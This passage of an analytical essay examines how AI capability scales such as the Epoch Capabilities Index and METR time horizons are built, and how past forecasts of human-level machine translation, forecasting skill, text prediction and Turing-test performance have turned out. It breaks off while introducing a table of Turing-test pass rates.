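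Epoch AI tried the clipped line on its real data. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic explained 86.4%, too small a difference to favor either. Lewis considers the choice fairly minor for the long-run picture. That seems right, since models' index values have a correlation of about 0.97 with their rank order, and any sensible curve would still show the general climb. The choice matters more for judging whether one release was a bigger advance than another.

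A deeper problem is that the formula gives every benchmark the same shape of curve, only shifted and stretched. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding projects should all turn ability into scores in the same way. If each benchmark could have its own increasing curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models, and the distances between them could be almost anything.

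The varying slopes also mean that a point on the index has no single practical meaning. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles about finding hidden rules. The two are equally difficult on the index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Ten more points multiply a model's odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

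If all the slopes were equal, each point would multiply the odds of success by the same factor everywhere, and the index would have a real unit. That unit would still measure success on benchmark questions, so Lewis's second link would remain unsettled.

Epoch AI makes a stronger claim for its scale than this allows. Its *FAQ* calls the index linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The *FAQ* cautions that other things people care about need not be linear in the index, but it also treats a change in the index's slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

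One comparison in the original paper goes against the claim about impressiveness. When Epoch AI included data from before 2023, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0, though many people had found the first step more impressive. Epoch AI suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the second step seem less impressive, or that its estimates for early models were unreliable because there were so few scores. Either could be true. But impressions can't be what makes the scale linear if they don't count against it when they disagree with it.

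### One picture on two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a fairly straight line over time, while METR's time horizon, plotted in hours, curves sharply upwards. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

The index's own data support this. Epoch AI fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation:

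$$\text{horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

When the index came out, 5 points on the published scale corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, as the score rises in equal steps from 130 to 135, 140, 145 and 150, the horizon grows to 2, 4, 8 and 16 times its starting length. One reader replied to the essay with a comparison to Elo, the chess rating system. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% whatever their ratings, so each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, and steady growth in the rating means exponential growth in the odds.

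The horizon's exponential growth with the index is still a real finding, because METR timed people on its tasks independently of the models, and the times could have turned out differently. In Lewis's explanation, the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady gains in a model's ability let it complete exponentially longer tasks. METR found that its own engineers did tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the people it had hired for timing, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people.

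Lewis also argues that treating ability as proportional to minutes leads to an absurd result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so a single version update would have added 426 minutes of ability, more than the whole history of computing before it. This argument is not decisive, because any quantity that more than doubles adds more than its entire previous total, and nobody calls that absurd when it happens to a company's revenue. The example does show that minutes do not match the everyday idea of ability, but they may still be the right unit for someone who wants to know how long a job they can hand over.

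### Benchmarks built around the models

Both the index and the time horizon have shown faster progress since 2024, but Lewis doubts that either confirms the other. Benchmark makers want tests that separate the current leading models, so the tests change along with the models. Many tests released since 2024 involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time.

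Tasks with several steps also tend to have steep slopes. If a model's chance of getting a single step right rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks rises by 5 points, but its score on tasks that require ten such steps in a row rises by 25 points, from 35% to 60%. According to Lewis, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones.

METR's tasks have a similar division. The shortest quarter are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. The share of tasks that models complete starts to rise faster at about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out. Models could be improving at the same rate before and after that point if a given gain in ability raises the success rate more on the longer tasks than on the short ones.

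The index's formula gives each benchmark its own slope so that a steeper benchmark doesn't look like faster progress. But this correction is reliable only if the benchmarks share one shape of curve and test one kind of ability. Lewis admits that his evidence would look the same if the formula had corrected for the slopes properly and progress had sped up. The older benchmarks might also have shallow slopes only because most models in the data are recent and score near the top on them.

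Epoch AI refitted the index 100 times on random selections of benchmarks and got a median pace of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 from the full set. It also found that models rated on benchmarks that developers advertise came out 0.12 units higher than on other benchmarks, a difference that could be chance. These checks make it unlikely that a few unusual benchmarks drive the trend, but they can't detect a bias that most benchmarks share. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as three independent ones.

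A sharper test would score each model only on benchmarks released before it. Lewis hasn't run this test, partly because it would leave so little data that a real change could also disappear. In an exchange with a reader, he guessed that the speed-up would weaken only mildly in such a test and would survive a different choice of curve. He mainly argues that we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the speed-up is real. False alarms are also common even when the scale has no flaw. In simulations where progress never sped up, Epoch AI's method for detecting accelerations still reported one 38% of the time on average.

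### Forecasts that do not need equal steps

One commenter on the essay wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. That slightly overstates the agreement, given the claims in the FAQ, but much forecasting can continue even if forecasters accept the essay's argument.

Statements about order stay true under any rescaling. If a model beats the human baseline on accuracy, it also beats it on error rate and on odds. Some comparisons of size stay true as well. For example, the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-5 is greater than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on every scale that puts GPT-4 between the other two. Lewis accepts that people can sometimes also rank gaps that don't overlap. Most people would agree that the United States and North Korea are further apart in democracy than Iceland and the United States, even though democracy has no unit of measurement.

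Other scales have meaningful units because they count something people want. If a translator needs half as long to correct a machine's draft, the translator has saved time, whether or not the machine has become twice as good at translation. Task length and win rates against people have this advantage too. Another commenter pointed out that scientists generally work this way: they list the outcomes they need and what they can measure, then build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements and keep checking it.

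However, the units apply only to the outcome they count. Models' time horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026. METR's studies over that period estimated that AI made programmers anywhere from 20% slower to 20% faster, with many caveats. A win rate also depends on the judge as well as the contestants. In an example from Lewis, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can spot differences of 1% will nearly always choose her, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Her win rate therefore differs greatly between the two employers even though her productivity is the same.

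Good units also don't make a trend continue. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, and a commenter who also liked revenue noted that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Dollars have a true zero and equal steps, but that doesn't make the forecast credible.

A forecaster who only wants to know when a score will cross a threshold doesn't need to assume that equal steps in score are equal steps in ability. An accuracy of 99% is the same as an error rate of 1% or odds of 99 to 1, so a model reaches all three at the same time. The forecaster still has to choose a scale for extrapolating the trend, and in the example that choice changed the forecast from under one year to eight years. Backtests can help identify the best scale for this purpose, which is the one on which past trends continued most predictably, even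 if its steps have no meaning in terms of ability.

Lewis accepts forecasts of when a score will reach a threshold as forecasts about the score, but objects that the forecaster must then show how the threshold relates to what people care about. Someone who predicts human-level language on the day a score reaches 90 avoids the question of equal steps, but still has to show that a model with a score of 90 can do what people with that score can do.

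## How forecasts of machine language ability have turned out

Since the 1950s, forecasters have been predicting when machines will match human language ability, and some of the dates they gave have passed. The earliest forecasts were for translation, one of the first language tasks people gave computers.

### The first forecasts for translation

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had chosen the sentences to suit both. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

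In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had been the first full-time researcher in machine translation, argued that fully automatic translation of high quality was not feasible at all. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. A reader knows the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program translating into a language with different words for the two has to choose between them, and grammar doesn't help. Bar-Hillel thought the program would need something like a universal encyclopedia, which nobody could supply because people know an endless number of such facts.

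He also explained why forecasts like Dostert's had seemed reasonable. Researchers had quickly solved many problems, but those were the easy ones, and the few that remained were very hard. The first premise of the straight-line argument therefore failed, because solving equal numbers of problems did not bring equal progress towards good translation.

The US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) was similarly gloomy in 1966. It reported that the Georgetown group had needed people to correct its machine's output in 1962, and that the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. American funding for machine translation mostly ended after the report.

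The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, called the general mistake the "first-step fallacy" and credited Bar-Hillel with the idea. The fallacy is to assume that an early success is a first step towards the goal. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky but won't reach it by climbing further.

Current language models readily work out that John's box is in a playpen. Bar-Hillel's story is famous, so it may have been in their training data, but they also get most newly written puzzles of this kind right, such as the one about which of two people has less time before school. They learned the relevant regularities by predicting text, rather than from the hand-written rules and facts that Bar-Hillel criticised.

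This refutes his claim that no program could do it, but it doesn't make Dostert's forecast right. Researchers mostly abandoned the hand-written rules used in the 1954 program, first for systems that learned statistics from existing translations and later for neural networks. Machines reached the goal with these later methods, several decades after Dostert expected. Dreyfus's argument removes a reason to expect success, but it isn't evidence that machines will never succeed.

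### A line through translators' editing time

Translated, a translation company in Rome, made a much better documented forecast in 2022. It used time to edit, which is the time a professional spends checking and correcting a machine's translation, divided by the number of words in the original. According to Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, the data covered more than 2 billion machine suggestions edited by 136,000 freelancers.

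The average fell in a nearly straight line, from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds at the end of the series. Translated projected that it would reach 1 second within several years. A top professional takes 1 second per word to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes, and the company called the crossing point "singularity". If the series ended in 2022, the line falls by 0.21 seconds a year and would reach 1 second 4.7 years later, around the end of 2026 or in 2027. TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) gave about five years from January 2023, and MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gave about six.

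Marco Trombetti, the company's chief executive, told TNW that it would happen within the decade for text of average complexity in the ten biggest languages. He thought it had already happened in a few languages and subjects, and that it might never happen for some rare languages.

Editing time has a meaningful unit, but that doesn't justify assuming its straight-line decline will continue. Translated hypothesized that each further gain takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that computing power, translated text and algorithms had been improving fast enough to keep up. If editing time instead fell by a constant proportion each year, it would take nearly nine years to go from 2 seconds to 1, reaching 1 second in about 2031.

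The rules for choosing the data matter even more than the shape of the curve. Translated dropped every sentence the translator had left unedited, reasoning that these carry no information about editing time. It also dropped sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, because these suggested an interruption or unusual complexity. An invented example with four equally long sentences shows how both rules can hide progress.

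| Sentence | Old engine, seconds per word | New engine, seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 (no edit needed) |
| Medium | 3 | 2.5 |
| Hard | 5 | 4.5 |
| Very hard | 12 | 9 |
| Average of all four | 5.5 | 4.25 |
| Average under Translated's rules | 3.3 | 5.3 |

The new engine translates every sentence better, yet the filtered average gets worse. The filter now excludes the easy sentence because its translation is too good, and includes the very hard one because its translation has improved enough. In the real data the average fell steadily, so these effects can't have dominated. Their size depends on how many sentences crossed each boundary each year, and Translated did not publish those counts with its forecast.

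The rule about unedited sentences also means that the average should level off somewhere above the 1-second target. That target comes from translations that need no editing, which the rule removes. As an engine approaches perfection, the average covers fewer and fewer sentences, and a perfect engine would leave none to average. The sentences that remain all contain something the translator wanted to change, so they take about a second per word to read and more time to fix.

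The series also combines data from different engines, because translators were free to choose which one they used. Most of the early data came from Google's statistical system and then from its neural one. After 2018, most translators moved to ModernMT, Translated's own product. ModernMT adapts to the corrections it receives, so some of the later gains may reflect how well it learned a particular job. Translated had expected a drop with each new kind of engine and suggested that gradual adoption had smoothed the drops out. The smooth trend therefore depended on new methods arriving in time, and the 1954 forecast failed because they did not.

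The data cover only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, for which machines have plenty of text to learn from. Machines were within a factor of two of the target in time, but a second measure from the same company made the gap look larger. Machine translations had about 50 errors per thousand words, compared with about 10 after one professional had reviewed them and 5 after two.

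Translated had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells both human and machine translation. The same announcement predicted that requests for professional translation would grow at least tenfold and demand for machine translation a hundredfold. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them.

### How translators rate the machines

Since the published series stops before the target date, the best check comes from WMT, an annual research competition in which human annotators judge machine translations, usually with a human translation mixed in. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at the language pairs for which annotators had marked and classified every error. The human translation ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it came eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two human translations for English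 to German came sixth and ninth of 19. Translated's data includes both Spanish and German, so by this measure machines had passed these translators about three years before the line was due to reach its target.

Three pairs are not many, and under another scoring method in the same competition, human translations were still in the top group for seven of eleven pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader competition, held in 2025, that used deliberately difficult texts. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. Of the 15 pairs that had a human translation, it was in the top group for six, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat it in ten. Because the annotators differed between pairs, the scores below are comparable only within a row.

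| Translation | Human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Parity with human translation does not guarantee a usable result. In the Maasai row, the machine narrowly won, but Kocmi and colleagues considered the translations largely unusable. They also note that professionals produced the human versions without all the revision that a published novel or a sworn translation gets. Kim and colleagues found that between 19% and 87% of the human passages, depending on the language pair, had at least one marked error.

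The annotators' scores may also be unreliable. On a shared set of passages, different annotators' scores for English to Chinese had a correlation of only 0.23. When a researcher with translation experience rechecked some of the Serbian results, she found nonexistent words that the annotators had missed and correct passages that they had marked as errors. She still scored Gemini higher than the human translator, though she considered slightly more of the human's passages unusually natural.

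*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an AI judge's ranking of translations. Machine translations corrected by people had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may simply favor wording that stays close to the original, as edited machine translations tend to. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether the ranking reflects that preference or a real difference in quality.

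Trombetti's qualifications have held up well. Annotators now rate machine translation as highly as ordinary professional work, or higher, for several widely used languages, but human translators were still well ahead in Icelandic in 2025. These ratings don't show whether editing time has reached 1 second, because a translation can be better than a hurried professional's and still need several corrections before a client will accept it.

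### When models would match expert forecasters

ForecastBench is a cleaner test because it had a fixed scale, a human score and a published date. It measures how well language models estimate the probability of real events, a different skill from translation or conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and compares the models with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting contests.

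The Brier score measures forecast accuracy as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

In autumn 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, estimated that the leading models were improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, the gap of 0.020 would close in 15 months. Their fitted line, which didn't have to pass through GPT-4.5's score, reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

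They presented this as evidence in a disagreement between Nate Silver, who had said that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and Tyler Cowen, who had said it would take one to two years.

The scores had two weaknesses. First, half of each model's score came from questions taken from prediction markets, and the models could see the market's current estimate. GPT-4.5 mostly copied that estimate, and its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. Second, the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, before GPT-4.5 existed, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare the two through other models and adjust for each question's difficulty.

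A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and again forecast that it would close in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, built by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, which is weaker support for parity because a small real gap could easily produce the same result.

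Cassi's system also differs from the models behind the 2025 line, which answered from a basic prompt without access to news. Cassi's system searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the answers of several models. The projected date was about right, but these additions may be part of the reason.

Good Judgment's main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that constantly improving machines are being compared with a human score from 2024. The objection is fair, although the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an obvious interest in the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged that this comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

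*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions with the market prices they had received. It found that none reliably beat those prices after allowing for the number of comparisons. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on these questions may therefore mean mainly that both are about as good as the market.

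A contest with live opponents avoids relying on an old human score. On Metaculus, teams of professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions each season. Metaculus (2026) reported a projection in February that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that the ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

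The live contest supports the ForecastBench result fairly well. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were close enough to expert forecasters that neither test could show which was ahead. This was a few months before the date projected by the trend line and well within the projection's interval.

### Benchmarks that outran the forecasters

People who relied on their judgement did much worse. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores that models would reach by June 2022 on benchmarks including MMLU, the exam benchmark from Epoch AI's backtest, and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The figures come from the blog Planned Obsolescence's review of such forecasts.

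| Benchmark | Best score when forecast | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had considered a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than they did, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. His forecasts for the following year were much more accurate. The actual scores in July 2023 fell near the middle of his forecast distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

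From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Superforecasters again underestimated progress on the benchmarks, while Steinhardt thought the machine-learning researchers had done reasonably well. The difference was specific to this subject. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate over 38 questions on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics.

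Part of the problem was the forecasts' inputs, such as the cost of training. The experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about \$100–180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence predicted that a run would probably cost more than \$1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the tournament's records found that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters.

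Extending a straight line through past scores would have predicted MMLU progress better than the forecasters did, but only from a lucky starting point. Models before GPT-3 scored around 25%, the same as guessing. If that score is dated to GPT-2's release in early 2019, the rise to GPT-3's 44% in mid-2020 is about 15 points a year. At that rate the score would have reached about 73% by June 2022, which is closer to the result than the forecasters' 57%. But the score was still 44% when they made their forecasts in mid-2021, so a line through the most recent year would have been flat.

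No reasonable straight-line extrapolation would have predicted the progress on MATH. There was only one useful earlier score, and even if models had risen from zero to 7% in the single year before January 2021, the line would have reached only about 17% by June 2022, when Google's Minerva scored 50%. The researchers who made the benchmark had looked at the trend across model sizes and concluded that, if it continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms. They were right that larger models alone would not be enough. Minerva also had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its working and chose its answer by voting among many attempts. The mistake was to assume that such improvements would take a long time.

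Elsewhere, the record of fitted trends is mixed. Barnett's trend line for WikiText-103 crossed the human value too early, at least under Metaculus's rules, while Finnveden's curves came close to the average scores of PaLM and GPT-4. ForecastBench's trend line did better than Silver's forecast of 10 to 15 years and about as well as Cowen's forecast of one to two years. Conditions were favourable for ForecastBench because many models had been scored on one scale and the remaining gap was smaller than the 0.030 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

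In Wilson's figures for the Metaculus forecasting contest, the bots trailed the professionals by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points in four consecutive quarters up to mid-2025. A straight line through those results widens the gap by 3.5 points a quarter, which would have put the bots at least 30 points behind by the spring of 2026, but they were only 1.25 points behind. Each season had new questions and new bots, and four noisy results were too few to show even whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

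## Where adult human level lies on these scales

The second premise of the straight-line argument is that human level is a fixed point on the scale. If a forecaster puts that point in the wrong place, the predicted date can be wrong even if the trend continues as expected. Forecasters have looked for the point in how well people predict text, in whether readers can tell a machine's text from a person's, and in people's benchmark scores.

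### People's skill at predicting text

Branwen and Barnett extrapolated towards a human loss that nobody had measured. Shlegeris and colleagues tried to measure it in two experiments, first reported in 2022. In one, 60 people earned \$30 an hour playing an online game in which they guessed each token of a web text before it was revealed. The players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and members of a Facebook group. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same texts, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1,400 times fewer parameters, beat every player.

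A few hours of practice made little difference. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Five hours is little compared with the years a chess champion trains, so these scores show what unpractised adults can do. Shlegeris and colleagues thought a few people might learn to beat the smallest models, but that even the best players would probably lose to much larger ones.

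The players also had to guess in tokens, but people don't think about text that way. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell whether it narrowed because the odd fragments had confused people or because the filter had removed many rare names, which models know well.

The other experiment estimated perplexity. Nobody can give a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, but comparisons between tokens contain the same information. Suppose the next word was "blue", and a reader thinks "green" was half as likely and "clear" a quarter as likely. If those were the only candidates, the reader's probability for "blue" would be $1/(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14)$, or 57%. In general, for a true next token $y$,

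$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is how likely the reader finds token $x$ relative to $y$. In each round, players saw the true token beside one that the model GPT-2-small had proposed, and chose one of eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%. Shlegeris and colleagues pooled 1,640 comparisons from 54 people, treating them all as having the same expectations, and corrected for having tested mostly likely alternatives. People came out worse than GPT-2-small.

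This result partly measures how well people handle percentages. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and anyone who picks 90% when they should pick 99% looks like a worse predictor than they are. One of the researchers later said peer review had shown that the original report was slightly overstated, but he remained confident that people do worse than the smallest models in practical use. The experiments are good evidence about whether people or models predict better, but they don't measure human loss precisely enough for a forecaster to plot it.

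Reading speed gives independent evidence. People read a word faster when they expect it, so a model that predicts words as people do should give low probability to the words that slow readers down. Oh and Linzen (2026) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that among earlier models, better predictors also matched reading times better. Among the more powerful models that researchers have tested since about 2022, better predictors match them worse, as one would expect if models had surpassed people at prediction and kept improving.

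Oh and Linzen attribute the models' lead to their having read more and forgetting less than people do. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born can't predict "Tupelo", and a reader of a long Russian novel may have forgotten a minor character whose name a model can still look up thousands of words later. They also note that a human baseline for prediction is hard to collect. Researchers traditionally ask people to complete a sentence such as "I purchased a" and count the answers. This works for common answers like "banana", but comparing two unlikely words would take many millions of participants. They call for new experiments on people as well as changes to the models.

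GPT-2 came out in 2019, so models had probably passed people on this measure before Branwen and Barnett published their forecasts. Yet GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that predicting text and writing it are different tasks. A writer only has to find one good continuation, but a predictor has to give sensible odds to every plausible one, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense.

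Averaging also hides important mistakes. Suppose a model predicts routine English slightly better than a person does, and saves 0.1 bits on each of 1,000 tokens. But it can't process the text's main argument correctly, so it uses 5 more bits than the person at each of three crucial tokens. The model's total is still 85 bits lower than the person's.

### How long a machine's text can pass for a person's

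Barnett objected that next-token prediction was the wrong test of human level. If engineers trained a robot to play tennis by imitating professionals, he argued, people would call it human-level when it played as well as a professional, not when it could predict a professional's next muscle movement. He preferred to look for the loss at which a judge could no longer tell a long machine-written text from a human one. He and Besiroglu based a forecasting method, the Direct Approach, on this idea.

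The method imagines a judge who reads a text one token at a time and starts with even odds on whether a person or a model wrote it. If the next word is "however", and a person would have written it there with a probability of 4% and the model with a probability of 2%, the odds in favour of a person double. Each token multiplies the odds in this way, so each adds something to their logarithm. When a person wrote the text, the average addition per token is

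$$\text{average of } \ln\frac{P_{\text{person}}}{P_{\text{model}}} = L - L_\infty ,$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on human text and $L_\infty$ is the entropy of that text, both in nats per token. The difference is the reducible loss. A judge who stops at odds of $r$ to 1 has to accumulate $\ln r$, so the number of tokens needed is about

$$T \approx \frac{\ln r}{L - L_\infty}.$$

Halving the reducible loss therefore doubles the text that the judge needs. This assumes an ideal judge who knows exactly how people and the model write. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that a real judge learns from each token in the same way but more slowly, so they multiplied $T$ by a constant slowdown factor $s$.

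A scaling law then connects the length of text to compute. With the best division of compute between parameters and text, the Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of about $1070/C^{0.154}$, where $C$ is training compute in FLOP. Substituting this into the formula for $T$ gives

$$T \approx \frac{s \ln r}{1070}\,C^{0.154}.$$

In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) assumes a judge who needs 10 times as much text as an ideal judge (a slowdown factor of 10) and who decides once the odds reach 10 to 1. GPT-4, trained with $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, has a reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token and could pass as human for about 170 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Doubling that length would take about 100 times the compute. Passing for the length of a 4,000-word scientific paper would take two billion times GPT-4's compute, which Liu estimated would cost 200 years of the world's economic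 output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

That price is based on fixed algorithms and hardware. Results on WikiText and the Penn Treebank up to 2023 suggest that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. If that rate continued, better algorithms alone would make up the factor of two billion in about 21 years.

The small exponent also makes the estimate extremely sensitive to guesses about judges and text length. Staff at Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, gave a 70% chance that the slowdown factor was between about 10 and 290. Moving across that range changes the compute requirement by a factor of about three billion. Their 70% range for the length of text a transformative AI would have to sustain, about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens, changes the requirement by a factor of more than 50 billion. If the two guesses are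 independent, the combined 70% range covers about 14 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's forecast from the human brain for covering more than 20 orders of magnitude.

Experiments could narrow these ranges. Liu roughly estimated the slowdown factor from an online game in which players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. After about 30 to 50 tokens, players guessed correctly 60–70% of the time, which implies a factor of 5 to 14. This is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and a lower slowdown factor means a model needs more compute to pass.

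### Objections to the Direct Approach

The 1.69 nats in the Chinchilla formula are an estimate of the lowest loss that one kind of model could reach on one collection of text. One reader objected that this need not equal the entropy of human writing. Barnett agreed, citing limits such as how much text a model can take in at once, but argued that the two should converge for a flexible enough kind of model.

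Even a small difference between the floor and the true entropy of English would matter a great deal for long texts. If the floor were 0.01 nats per token too high, an ideal judge could identify the output of even an infinitely large model after about 230 tokens, and a judge ten times slower could do so after about 2,300. Nobody knows the entropy of English that precisely. Liu converted the Chinchilla floor to 0.54 bits per character, while most of the other estimates he collected, many of them upper bounds, were around 0.8. The difference between those figures is about 80 times 0.01 nats per token.

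The same reader asked why loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people predict tokens worse than models do. Barnett replied that the method has almost nothing to do with people's skill at predicting. It compares models against text people write, which passes for human by definition. Another critic saw this as a flaw, because if the task is to produce what people produce, no machine can do it better than people. He doubted that he could pass such a test himself if he had to imitate the whole internet and the judge could learn his habits.

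A more basic objection is that a model could imitate skilled writing without having the skill. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that any lack of skill would eventually show in the text and reveal that a model wrote it. That works for a program, which a judge can run, but less well for a news report, which can read like a journalist's work even if nobody checked the facts or spoke to a source. It helps that the judge in their definition may use tools and take unlimited time, but that judge is very different from the slow reader in their formula. New scientific papers raise a similar problem, since they contain ideas that earlier papers don't. Barnett acknowledged this but pointed out that models already wrote original poems, so they were learning more than how to repeat their training text.

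In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach elegant but disliked its picture of a judge who changes their mind too slowly, since judges who knew they were doing this could change their minds faster. He thought real judges were more likely to misread evidence, taking a sign of a machine for a sign of a person. He also noted that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a glaring mistake. If such a mistake appears once every 2,000 tokens, the judge will usually identify the model within a few thousand tokens, even if its average loss is tiny.

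Sempere recommended publishing the work and described its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. If a model that is indistinguishable from people must be competent, then the compute needed for indistinguishability is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. Much less might be enough, because a machine can be competent without seeming human. Go programs, for example, beat every human player with moves that no person would make.

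Reasoning training makes the true requirement harder to infer from this bound. It rewards a model for correct answers whether or not a person would have written them, so the model can gain skill without getting better at imitation. The bound can still hold, since a developer could ignore the newer methods and keep scaling up imitation, but the true requirement could be many orders of magnitude lower. Barnett's central estimate was $10^{30}$ to $10^{35}$ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that the existing alternatives were probably worse.

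### Recent Turing tests

Alan Turing proposed a live version of this test in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. He also predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* distinguishes this forecast from the test itself.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used Turing's original arrangement. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part, some students and others paid online participants. Some models received a "persona" prompt describing the sort of person to imitate and how that person writes. A machine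 that imitated people perfectly would be chosen as the human half the time.

An earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each participant one partner, either a person or a machine. The last column of the table shows how often people passed as human in the same test. In the side-by-side tests, this is 100% minus the machine's rate.

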